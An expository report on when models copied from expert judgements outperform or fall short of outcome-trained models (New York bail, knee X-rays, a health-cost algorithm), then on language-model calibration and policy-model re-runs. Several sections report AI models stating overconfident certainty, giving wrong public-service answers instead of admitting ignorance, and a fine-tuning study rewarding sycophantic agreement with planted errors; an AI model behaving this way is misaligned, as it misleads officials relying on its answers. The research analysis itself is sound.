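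The case for expert-trained models rests on many small studies. Kaufmann and Wittmann gathered 35 of them, covering 52 tasks and the judgments of 532 experts and 578 novices. The tasks included forecasting hail, predicting bankruptcies and guessing which psychiatric patients would become violent within a week. Most judges worked from written profiles. Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges learned how accurate they had been, because people making real decisions rarely find out.

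Across the tasks, the copy's validity exceeded the judge's accuracy by an average of 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. That is more than double the 0.03 that Goldberg found for a typical psychologist, and close to the gap of 0.09 in Karelaia and Hogarth's larger review. The improvement is modest, but it would cost little for an agency that already has its experts' past judgements on file.

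The gains on individual tasks range from −0.19 to 0.73. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 of the 52 tasks as successes for the copy, but the gains they list are positive for only 35. Six are zero and eleven are negative. The median gain is 0.04, lower than the average because a few very large gains pull the average up. The two largest, 0.73 and 0.67, come from one study in which eight students predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale.

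Even two versions of the same task can give opposite results. In Hammond's study, ten psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from inkblot responses, and copies of the psychologists scored 0.05 higher than the psychologists themselves. Grebstein's 1963 study also used inkblots to estimate IQ, but with only 30 patients. There the copies scored between 0.14 and 0.17 lower than the clinicians and 0.19 lower than the students. An agency choosing between its experts and their copies would have had little way of knowing beforehand which study its task resembled.

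Novices gained more from copying than experts did (0.12 against 0.03), as one would expect if experience makes people more consistent. A weather forecasting study fits this explanation. Two experts and two students forecast temperature and rainfall, and copying produced no gain on any of the four tasks. Forecasters learn every day whether they were right, so perhaps they had little noise left to remove. But the pattern reversed when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar distortions, using 44 of the tasks. The average gain rose to 0.23, and experts gained slightly more than novices. They regard the corrected figure as more accurate. However, it assumes cleaner measurements than an agency's own records, so 0.07 is probably a better guide to what an agency would observe.

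The gain was also larger where the outcome was objective, such as a share price or a temperature. It averaged 0.08 on those 33 tasks and 0.03 on the four where the outcome was somebody's opinion. With only four such tasks, the confidence intervals overlap widely and the difference may be chance. A more basic weakness is that these four tasks check opinions against another opinion. In one, thirteen physicians rated the severity of heart failure, and the "outcome" was a single other physician's judgement. If all fourteen had learned the same mistaken rule, the study would have recorded high accuracy.

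### New York judges and a model of their decisions

The 52 tasks show how often a copy beats the expert it imitates, but most of the studies were small and the copies were simple weighted sums. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges, a copy of them and an outcome-trained model on a real decision at a far larger scale. The data covered 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 for whom a judge decided whether to grant release before trial. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the outcome to predict was a missed court date.

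The outcome-trained model consists of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. It uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Judges had the same facts, could see the defendant's demeanour and clothing, and had a release recommendation from a six-item checklist. The study therefore compares the model with judges who already had some statistical help.

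Among the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, the judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. This alone does not prove that the judges made a mistake, since a judge might know the risk and still think it does not justify jail.

Missing outcomes also make a fair comparison difficult. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and nobody can observe whether the rest would have returned to court. If the model recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, no record shows whether the model or the judge was right. Kleinberg and colleagues give gang tattoos as an example. Suppose judges never release young people who have one, and the data do not record tattoos. The young people who are released will then have a good record, and a model will wrongly predict that the jailed ones would have behaved equally well.

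Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences between judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers started with the defendants the lenient judges had released and simulated jailing more of them, in order of predicted risk, until they matched the stricter judges' release rate. Everyone the lenient judges had jailed stayed in jail. The researchers could therefore compare the result with the stricter judges' results without guessing any missing outcomes.

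To copy the judges, the researchers trained another model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, without giving it any information about who later missed court. They then repeated the procedure with this "predicted judge" and simulated jailing defendants, starting with those it rated most likely to be jailed.

| Who chooses the additional people to jail | Fall in missed court dates when jailing rises by 6.6 points | Rise in jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
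|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| The predicted judge | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| The outcome-trained model | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Kleinberg and colleagues describe the predicted judge, their copy of the human judges, as getting "roughly halfway" to the gain from the outcome-trained model. For this group of judges, the fraction depends on the measure. The copy achieves half of the possible saving in jail places, but only about a third of the possible extra fall in missed court dates. It misses the rest because of errors that the judges share, or at least repeat often enough for the copy to reproduce them. An agency that had only the copy would have seen it beat the judges and might have stopped there, unaware that a larger improvement was possible with the same facts about each defendant.

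Surprisingly, the copy predicted better than the judges despite having less information. Economists commonly assume that when a decision departs from what the recorded facts predict, the decision-maker has private knowledge. If the judges had used such knowledge well, discarding it should have made the predictions worse. The predictions improved, so on balance the unrecorded influences (perhaps a defendant's manner or the judge's mood) added noise. In lens-model terms, removing inconsistency improved the predictions much more than anything the judges knew beyond the file.

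The predicted judge pools the habits of many judges, so it may outperform them for the same reason that an average of several officers beats one. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues built separate copies of individual judges, using only those with at least 5,000 cases, and these copies also outperformed the judges' actual decisions. Copying therefore removed noise within each judge's own decisions as well as differences between judges.

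That noise was greatest among the highest-risk defendants. Judges treated low-risk defendants consistently, but they jailed some high-risk defendants and treated others with similar records as if they were low-risk. The second-most-lenient judges jailed more people than the most lenient ones. All of those additional people could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

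### Putting a bound on the missing outcomes

The comparison between strict and lenient judges only covers jailing more people. To estimate what would happen if a model chose whom to release, Kleinberg and colleagues ranked all defendants by predicted risk and simulated releasing the safest. For defendants the judges had jailed, they used the outcomes of similar defendants who had been released. At the judges' release rate, missed court dates fell by 24.7% in the simulation. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 42% fewer people with the same number of missed dates.

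These figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. To test how much this matters, the researchers made the assumption steadily more pessimistic. In an invented example, 100 defendants have a predicted risk of 30%. The most lenient judges would release 80 of them, and a typical judge releases 50. The lenient judges would have released 30 of the 50 people the typical judge jails, and those judges' records show that such people miss court about 30% of the time. Nobody has evidence about the other 20. In the worst case, all of them would have missed court, which raises the average risk of the 50 jailed defendants from 30% to 58%.

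With this worst-case assumption applied throughout, 58.3% of the reduction in missed court dates and 44.2% of the reduction in jailing remain. The city could still have cut missed dates by about 14%, or jailing by about 18%. The lenient judges were probably wrong about some of the people they jailed, so the true gain is probably larger. The bound is tight enough to be useful because most of the simulated gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on record.

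Judges care about more than missed court dates, and the model might do worse on other outcomes. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced re-arrests, including those for violent crimes. The share of Black and Hispanic people in jail rose slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%, but the researchers could hold it at the judges' level with almost no loss of performance. They chose bail because its legal purpose is narrow. Sentencing would not allow the same comparison, because judges also weigh punishment, deterrence and remorse, which a prediction of reoffending leaves out. All the estimates assume that judges follow the model's ranking, although in practice they can override it.

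The results were similar outside New York. In data on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties, a model trained on outcomes would have reduced missed court dates and re-arrests by 18.8% at the same release rate. The predicted judge again did better than the actual judges. These data do not identify individual judges, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison of strict and lenient judges, and the 18.8% figure depends more heavily on guesses about how people held in jail would have behaved if released.

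### A grading scale that missed some of the pain

In the bail study, the judges and the outcome-trained model worked towards the same goal. Experts can also pass on an error in the scale they use, which even a perfectly consistent expert would reproduce. Doctors grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and a patient's grade affects whether they qualify for a knee replacement. Black patients and patients on low incomes report more pain than others with the same grade. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage to the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

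The history of the scale makes the second explanation plausible. Kellgren and Lawrence developed it in the 1950s from a population that was "not very diverse", according to *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), a report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, describe that population as white and British, with a way of life unlike that of Americans today. The scale may therefore leave out signs that matter in other patients.

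Jure Leskovec, who had also worked on the bail study, and colleagues at four universities tested this by changing what the model learned from. They trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray the pain that the patient reported on a standard questionnaire. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained it on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295 people. Nearly a fifth of the patients were Black.

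The researchers then measured how much the racial gap in pain shrank when they compared patients whose knees were equally bad. It shrank by 9% among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, and by 43% among patients with the same score from the network. A 10-point gap, with Black patients reporting more pain, would fall to 9.1 points with the grades and 5.7 points with the network's scores. The 9% figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 3% to 16%), but even at the low end of the estimated ratio of the two percentages, the network's scores explained about three times as much of the gap as the grades did.

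If the developers had trained the same network on the radiologists' grades, the more usual choice, a perfect copy would have explained the same 9%. It could have graded thousands of X-rays without fatigue and agreed with the best radiologists, so a hospital testing it against them would have found nothing wrong.

The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. The researchers trained some networks without any of the Black patients, and others without an equal number of the remaining patients. The networks whose training data included Black patients predicted pain better and explained more of the racial gap. Training on patients' reports therefore worked better than training on the grades, but the reports had to come from the right range of patients.

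Stanford HAI quotes Leskovec as concluding that "the pain is in the knee". This somewhat overstates the evidence, because more than half of the gap remains unexplained and some of it may well come from outside the knee. Grote and Keeling write that the researchers have no causal account of what the network detects, and that its features are hard to interpret. A doctor therefore can't yet look at an X-ray and point to the missing sign. Grote and Keeling also raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that the network is less accurate for white patients.

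### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

A widely used American health algorithm illustrates the risk of always preferring outcomes to expert opinion, as the bail and knee studies might suggest developers should. Hospitals and insurers use software of this kind to choose patients for programmes that provide additional nurses and appointments, and the industry estimates that they apply it to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm's developers trained it on an outcome, the cost of a patient's care in the following year. It predicted cost well, but the developers were using cost as a proxy for how ill the patient would be.

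For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually complete access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

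The cause was the gap between needing care and getting it. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty with transport or time off work, and less trust between patients and doctors. Predicting costs accurately therefore meant rating Black patients as healthier than they were. This happened even though the algorithm didn't use race.

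Patients with the same score from the algorithm went on to have roughly the same costs whatever their race. At the middle of the range, for example, the average was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Anyone who accepted cost as the outcome and checked the predictions against it would have found no problem. Someone who asked what the score predicted could have questioned that assumption without understanding the software.

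Obermeyer and colleagues then trained their own models on the same patients, in the same way, changing only what the models predicted. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, they made up 26.7%. The models' accuracy differed much less. The highest-risk group chosen by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, and the group chosen by the illness model for 12.1%. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten such products on how well they predicted costs. A buyer who compared these two models that way would have picked the cost model, which was the more biased one.

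Doctors did little to correct for the choice of outcome behind the scores. Patients in roughly the top 45% of scores were referred to their own doctors, who saw information about each patient and decided whether to enrol them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. If the illness model had chosen among those same patients, the figure would have been 26.9%. The doctors may have had unrecorded administrative reasons for some of their choices.

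The assumption was not hard to change once somebody had found it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased* reported that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. According to a summary by the American health research foundation NIHCM, bias falls by 84% when the model also predicts the number of chronic illnesses.

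In both the knee and health-cost studies, the developers improved the model by replacing a convenient label with one closer to the programme's purpose. Although the radiologists' grade was an expert opinion and the cost was a recorded fact, both were substitutes, and each left out something that mattered more for some patients than for others. The outcome in the bail study was better only because a missed court date is almost exactly what judges had to predict under the law. Re-arrest, which the national data include, is a less direct measure because it depends partly on where the police patrol, so a model trained on it may also learn some of their habits.

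### Language models and the judgements of raters

A language model trained on preferences is in the same position as the predicted judge, because it learns from raters' opinions even when a question has a correct answer. In an invented example, raters compare 100 pairs of answers about flood safety, each with one right answer and one wrong one. The right answer is the more confident one in 70 pairs, and the wrong answer is in the other 30. The raters cannot tell which answer is right, and they choose the more confident one 80% of the time. A typical rater picks the right answer in 62 pairs (56 of the 70 and 6 of the 30). A model that has learned which answer raters usually prefer always picks the more confident one, so it is right in 70 pairs.

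The model chooses correctly in 8 more pairs than the rater, much as the predicted judge outperformed the judges. But in the 30 pairs where the confident answer is wrong, the rater chooses correctly 6 times and the model never does. Some of the raters' noise led them to the correct answer despite their shared preference for confident ones. The model removes that noise, so it always follows the preference. The same would happen with any other habit the raters share, such as favouring longer answers or answers that cite a senior official.

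Developers can measure how strong these habits are wherever the right answers are known. They would give the same questions to the raters, a model trained on the raters' choices, and a model trained on correct answers, then compare the responses. This is fairly easy for factual questions but harder for most policy questions. If a town closes its schools, for example, no one can observe what would have happened had they stayed open, so there is no answer key for whether the town should have closed them.

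Developers can also ask experts to write a grading rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, and train the model to score well on it. This probably removes some noise, since a list is easier to apply consistently than an overall impression. A reviewer can also read a rubric more easily than thousands of separate choices by raters. But a rubric still passes on the experts' blind spots. If the river county's officers wrote one and forgot the dialysis clinic, an answer that spent a paragraph on the clinic might even lose marks because it had less room for the listed points.

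### Carrying the comparison to other decisions

The size of the inherited error in one task is a poor guide to its size in another. A copy of New York judges inherited enough of their repeated mistakes to miss between half and two-thirds of the available gain, depending on the measure. The radiologists' scale missed most of what the network found. Copies of weather forecasters did exactly as well as the forecasters. The river county can't use these figures to work out how much its officers' rankings leave out.

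Some agencies could make the comparison themselves. A child-welfare hotline receives thousands of calls, and if shifts decide which screener takes a call, strict and lenient screeners hear similar ones. The agency could start with the calls that its most lenient screeners did not investigate, and look for later injuries in hospital records. It could then test whether a model trained to copy the screeners, or one trained on those injuries, would have picked out the dangerous calls better than the stricter screeners did. Hospital records would miss injured children whom nobody took to a hospital, but they would be a better source than later calls to the hotline, because neighbours and teachers report some families more readily than others.

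## How well language models judge their own certainty

A child-welfare agency with thousands of recorded calls can measure how often its model is right. An official who asks a language model one question usually has no such record and has to judge the answer partly by how sure it sounds. That works only if the model sounds surer when it is more likely to be right.

### How researchers measure calibration

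*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signs of a language model's confidence. The first is the probability the model assigns to each word of its answer, which users normally can't see. The second is a number the model states on request, such as "80% sure". The third is behaviour, such as hedging or refusing to answer. These signs can conflict, and an official reading the text sees only the stated numbers and the hedging.

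To test stated confidence, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers and request a probability with each reply. They group the replies by that probability and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |share right in group m − average confidence in group m|

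Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. In an invented test of 100 answers, the calculation looks like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 15 points | 6 points |
| 75% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 5 points | 2 points |
| 55% | 20 | 13 (65%) | 10 points | 2 points |

The last column adds up to a calibration error of 10 points, usually written as 0.10. Average confidence is 79% and 73% of the answers are right, so overall overconfidence is 6 points. This is less than the calibration error because underconfidence in the 55% group cancels part of the overconfidence in the other groups.

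Good calibration alone doesn't help an official find the wrong answers, just as the forecaster who gave every psychiatric patient the same 47% chance of psychosis didn't help tell patients apart. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them perfectly.

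### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions ranging from true-or-false trivia to logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

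That average depends heavily on the choice of questions. Most of the models were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, and overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got only 58.6% right. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues wrote questions about lifespans. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess.

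For the hardest version, within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the actual probability was 9.6%. For the easiest, within 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The actual probability thus rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it mainly to noise. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This is unfortunate for policy because officials are most likely to want advice on hard questions, where the models are overconfident.

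Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, judged their certainty on the lifespan questions much better than ordinary chat models did. Their average calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The two groups guessed ages about equally well (their guesses had a 54.2% and a 52.8% chance of being close enough), but the chat models stated 66.5% confidence and the reasoning models 53.5%. The reasoning models were also generally newer and larger, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Michael and colleagues add that the models may have seen the life tables in training.

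### Small tests of newer models

Developers publish little about the calibration of their current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and six other models, and found dozens of test results but none on calibration. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration results.

Independent tests of newer models are small. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Both got more than 90% right, with calibration errors of 0.048 and 0.029. The researchers then kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence, for instance by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Rewording moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across the threshold of 80% confidence.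 An office that accepted any answer above that threshold would have treated up to one in eleven differently because of the wording.

The test's results also depend on how answers are marked. When Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand, they found that automatic marking had counted four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Claude's as wrong. Because each model made only eight or nine real errors, these marking mistakes would have made both look noticeably more overconfident than they were.

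Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models a much harder task. Three people had answered an exam question about happiness by hand, and the models had to match each answer to its writer's age and sex. The task was deliberately misleading because the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Share right |
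|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 86% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% |

Three texts can't establish how these models behave in general, but they show that models available at the same time can differ enormously and that the most confident model can be the least accurate. Five of the six models were as confident when wrong as when right, or more so. Even if a model's average confidence matches its accuracy, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did, its stated confidence may not help identify the wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 was overconfident by 65 points, while DeepSeek Flash had a good result on trivia, so an agency can't assume that one developer's models are well calibrated on every task.

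### How training changes confidence

A language model first learns to predict text. Suppose that in the training text a certain question is followed by "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. This penalty is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so its average is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives this as the reason models tend to be well calibrated at this stage. But the probabilities match the text rather than the world, so if most writers share a mistake, the model will give that mistake a high probability.

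Preference training, which usually comes later, instead aims for answers that people prefer. It often uses a reward model, which predicts how human raters would judge an answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. A language model trained to earn high scores from such a reward model learns to sound confident.

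Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If each pair appears with a single fixed winner, widening the gap always improves the training score a little, so training can push an answer's probability past its real chance of being right.

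Reinforcement learning on correctness rewards the model with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Suppose a kind of question has two possible answers, and on the information available answer A is right 60% of the time. A model that gives A with probability q earns on average

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward is highest when q, the probability that the model answers A, is 1. Training on text would have left this probability at 60%, but training for reward pushes it towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Anyone who reads the model's word probabilities as confidence will then see near certainty.

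When training rewards only correct answers, the reward is the same whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence, so training neither encourages nor corrects overstated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared eight rewards that never give a model reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Rewarding correctness alone generally produced the most overconfident models.

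Xie and colleagues tested the effect on word probabilities by training copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three ways on the same seven kinds of question. They trained one copy to imitate correct answers, some of which the model had written itself, and the others with reinforcement learning or preference pairs.

| Additional training | Share right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
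| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitating correct answers | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Preference pairs | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

These numbers support only part of the theory. Reinforcement learning and preference pairs both slightly reduced the calibration error, although Xie and colleagues write in their summary that these methods "degraded confidence reliability". They attribute the reduction to the rise in accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't change. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much damage that first round did. The clearest result is that imitating correct answers can repair calibration afterwards, at least on the kinds of question used for the repair.

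Xie and colleagues let the original and repaired models look up documents whenever their confidence fell below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased how often the original model looked things up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. The repaired model's rate rose from under 2% to over 83%. An agency that wanted staff to review doubtful answers could adjust the amount of review with the repaired model but hardly at all with the original.

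A bad reward doesn't always ruin calibration quickly. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for sounding certain. After 750 training steps, its calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a change that could easily be due to chance. The model had resisted the planted answers in two of three trial prompts before training, and longer training might have had more effect. Sahoo also adjusted the finished models' probabilities with a formula fitted to 200 questions with known answers, which cut their calibration errors by 40% to 64%.

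### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' reward, correctness minus the Brier score, favors stated confidence that matches a model's real chance of being right. Tan and colleagues tested what happens when developers misjudge the balance between correctness and the Brier score. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several sources, some of which had been removed.

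| Reward | Right on easy questions | Right on medium questions | Right on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, would incur an average penalty of 0.21. Rewarding correct answers but subtracting twice the Brier score creates a milder form of this problem. An answer with probability p of being right, given with confidence p, then scores p − 2p(1 − p) on average. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model scores higher with a surely wrong answer and zero confidence,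 which scores zero. As the formula implies, accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions.

In some of those failures, the model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. An official might well prefer that to a confident guess, but would lose answers that had a 40% chance of being right and might have been worth checking. With the standard balance, the model kept nearly all its accuracy, and its confidence was well calibrated on a set of mathematics problems.

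*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar result. A reward that penalised confident errors most heavily reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The confidence levels a model states before reinforcement learning also matter, because this training can only reward what the model already does some of the time. A model that almost always states 95% will rarely produce a 40% that can be rewarded. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore proposes first training the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence.

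### When several models agree

An official who distrusts one model might ask several and look for agreement. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small models, each with at most 3 billion parameters, on 1,560 questions. Their method estimates each model's reliability from how the models' answers agree, then weights its answers accordingly. The combination was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best single model, but its average confidence was 99.1% and its calibration error was 0.223.

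About a third of that excess confidence arises because each model answered every question eight times and the method treated the eight answers as independent evidence. If a model is right 75% of the time on questions with two possible answers, one answer justifies odds of 3 to 1 that it is correct. Counting eight identical answers as independent raises those odds to 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1, even though the repeats add little information.

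When Rozza and colleagues gave each model the weight of a single answer, average confidence fell to 91.7% and accuracy barely changed. The models were still overconfident by about 15 points. Shared errors probably explain part of this, because the method also assumes that the nine models err independently. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 44% of the time, 10 to 12 points more often than if their errors were independent. Models from different families agreed on errors as often as models from the same family. A ministry that buys from two suppliers to get a second opinion may therefore get much the same opinion from both.

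Repeating a question to one model has the same weakness. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, DeepSeek made nine errors and Claude made eight. For four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Claude's, three further attempts all repeated the wrong answer, much as the county officers all forgot the dialysis clinic.

### Questions about public services

Public services are a fairly good subject for testing a model's advice, because its answers can be checked against official rules. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested popular models on 22,066 questions that a member of the public might ask, such as how to apply for a benefit. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) describes how the researchers built the questions and answers from the text of the government's website and used a language model to grade the replies.

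Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many replies were correct, but quality varied widely, especially on specialised or less common questions. The models rarely replied that they didn't know something, and attempted every question even when their replies were incomplete or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Anyone who followed that advice would have gone to court unnecessarily. Another model gave wrong conditions for an allowance paid to people who look after a child whose parents have died.

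These findings concern the models' behaviour rather than the probabilities they stated, but they fit the account of tests that give no credit for "I don't know". The models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, which were not their developers' strongest. Stronger models might make fewer errors, but the institute found that small models often did about as well as large ones on these questions. A language model that grades other models' answers may also share some of their mistakes, though checking each reply against official text limits that risk.

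### Advice in a crisis

Many policy questions have no official text to check a model's answer against. Suppose a foreign ministry asks a model how to respond to a neighbour's patrol boats in its waters, and the model recommends sending a frigate, with 85% confidence. The 85% might be the chance that the boats will leave, the chance that sending the frigate is better than any alternative, or the chance that experienced diplomats would agree. The ministry could check whether the boats left, but not whether the frigate was the best choice, because it can try only one option. It could ask the diplomats, but would learn only whether the model matches their opinion.

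Before anyone relies on a model, simulated crises can usefully show how readily it recommends force and whether small changes to the briefing alter its advice, but they don't remove this difficulty. The other side's reactions in a simulation come from the designers' rules or from another model, so a recommendation that ends a simulated crisis peacefully might start a war in a real one.

The form of the answer also matters. A quiz answer is right or wrong, while a two-page memo may contain thirty claims, some true, some false and some matters of judgement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that researchers have not yet agreed on what confidence and correctness mean for such text. Meyer and colleagues attached a probability to each claim in short biographies. Average confidence was 92% for claims that an encyclopedia supported and 83% for the five that it contradicted. Five is a small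 sample, but readers who saw confidence that high would have had little reason to doubt those claims.

Quizzes also make the task easier by listing the possible answers. When Lee removed the list of ages and sexes and asked for an age, Claude Fable 5's success rate on the 17-year-old's text fell from 92% to 26%, and three other models never guessed within three years of the correct age. A ministry in a crisis has no list of options that is certain to include the right one.

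Even a well-calibrated probability may not show the ministry why an outcome is uncertain. A model could put the chance that the boats will leave at 60% because the neighbour hasn't decided yet, or because the model lacks facts that an intelligence officer could supply. The ministry should prepare for both outcomes in the first case and ask the officer in the second, but calibration measures don't distinguish between the two cases.

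The ministry can make some of the advice testable by asking for forecasts, such as the probability that the boats will leave within a week, instead of recommendations. It would then need many forecasts to judge the model's calibration. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 20 forecasts, but its true success rate is 75%. A well-calibrated model would get 15 or fewer right only about 4% of the time, so a result that low would be good evidence of overconfidence. But the overconfident model would do that badly only 59% of the time, so the test would miss it 41% of the time. Twenty comparable incidents at sea might take a decade to collect, and by then the ministry would be using a different model.

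## Policy models re-run, re-checked and compared

A ministry can test a model by changing its assumptions and running it again, even if collecting enough outcomes to check its predictions would take ten years. If a small, reasonable change in the assumptions changes the result a lot, the original figure was less certain than it looked. An unchanged result is weaker evidence, because the people re-running the model may not have changed the assumption that matters. Re-running a model also can't show which version is right. Researchers have re-run several models whose results governments or central banks were already using, and the results often changed more than the original publications had suggested.

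### An energy model that returned its inputs

In 1981 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War, published *Energy in a Finite World*. The study took seven years and used linked computer models. World energy use rose from 8 terawatts in 1975 to about 36 in 2030 in its high scenario and 22 in its low one. Fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, supplied about a seventh of the 2030 total in both scenarios.

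Keepin and Wynne (1984), in *Technical analysis of IIASA energy scenarios*, examined how the models arrived at this supply of energy. They found that the outputs largely reproduced the inputs, because the analysts had set limits on how fast each source could grow and the results mostly followed those limits. They also found the projections highly unstable, because minor changes to the assumed costs could produce a very different mix of fuels. They concluded that the projections rested on "informal guesswork".

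The supply model could repeat its inputs and still be unstable because it used linear programming, which finds the cheapest mix of fuels within set limits. Suppose a region needs 100 units of electricity, nuclear power costs 4.9 per unit and coal 5.0, and the analysts allow at most 40 units of nuclear. The cheapest mix is 40 units of nuclear and 60 of coal, so the result for nuclear is simply the limit the analysts set. If the cost of nuclear power rises by 3%, to 5.05, the cheapest mix becomes 100 units of coal. The mix stays the same until a change in cost alters which fuel is cheaper, and then it shifts abruptly.

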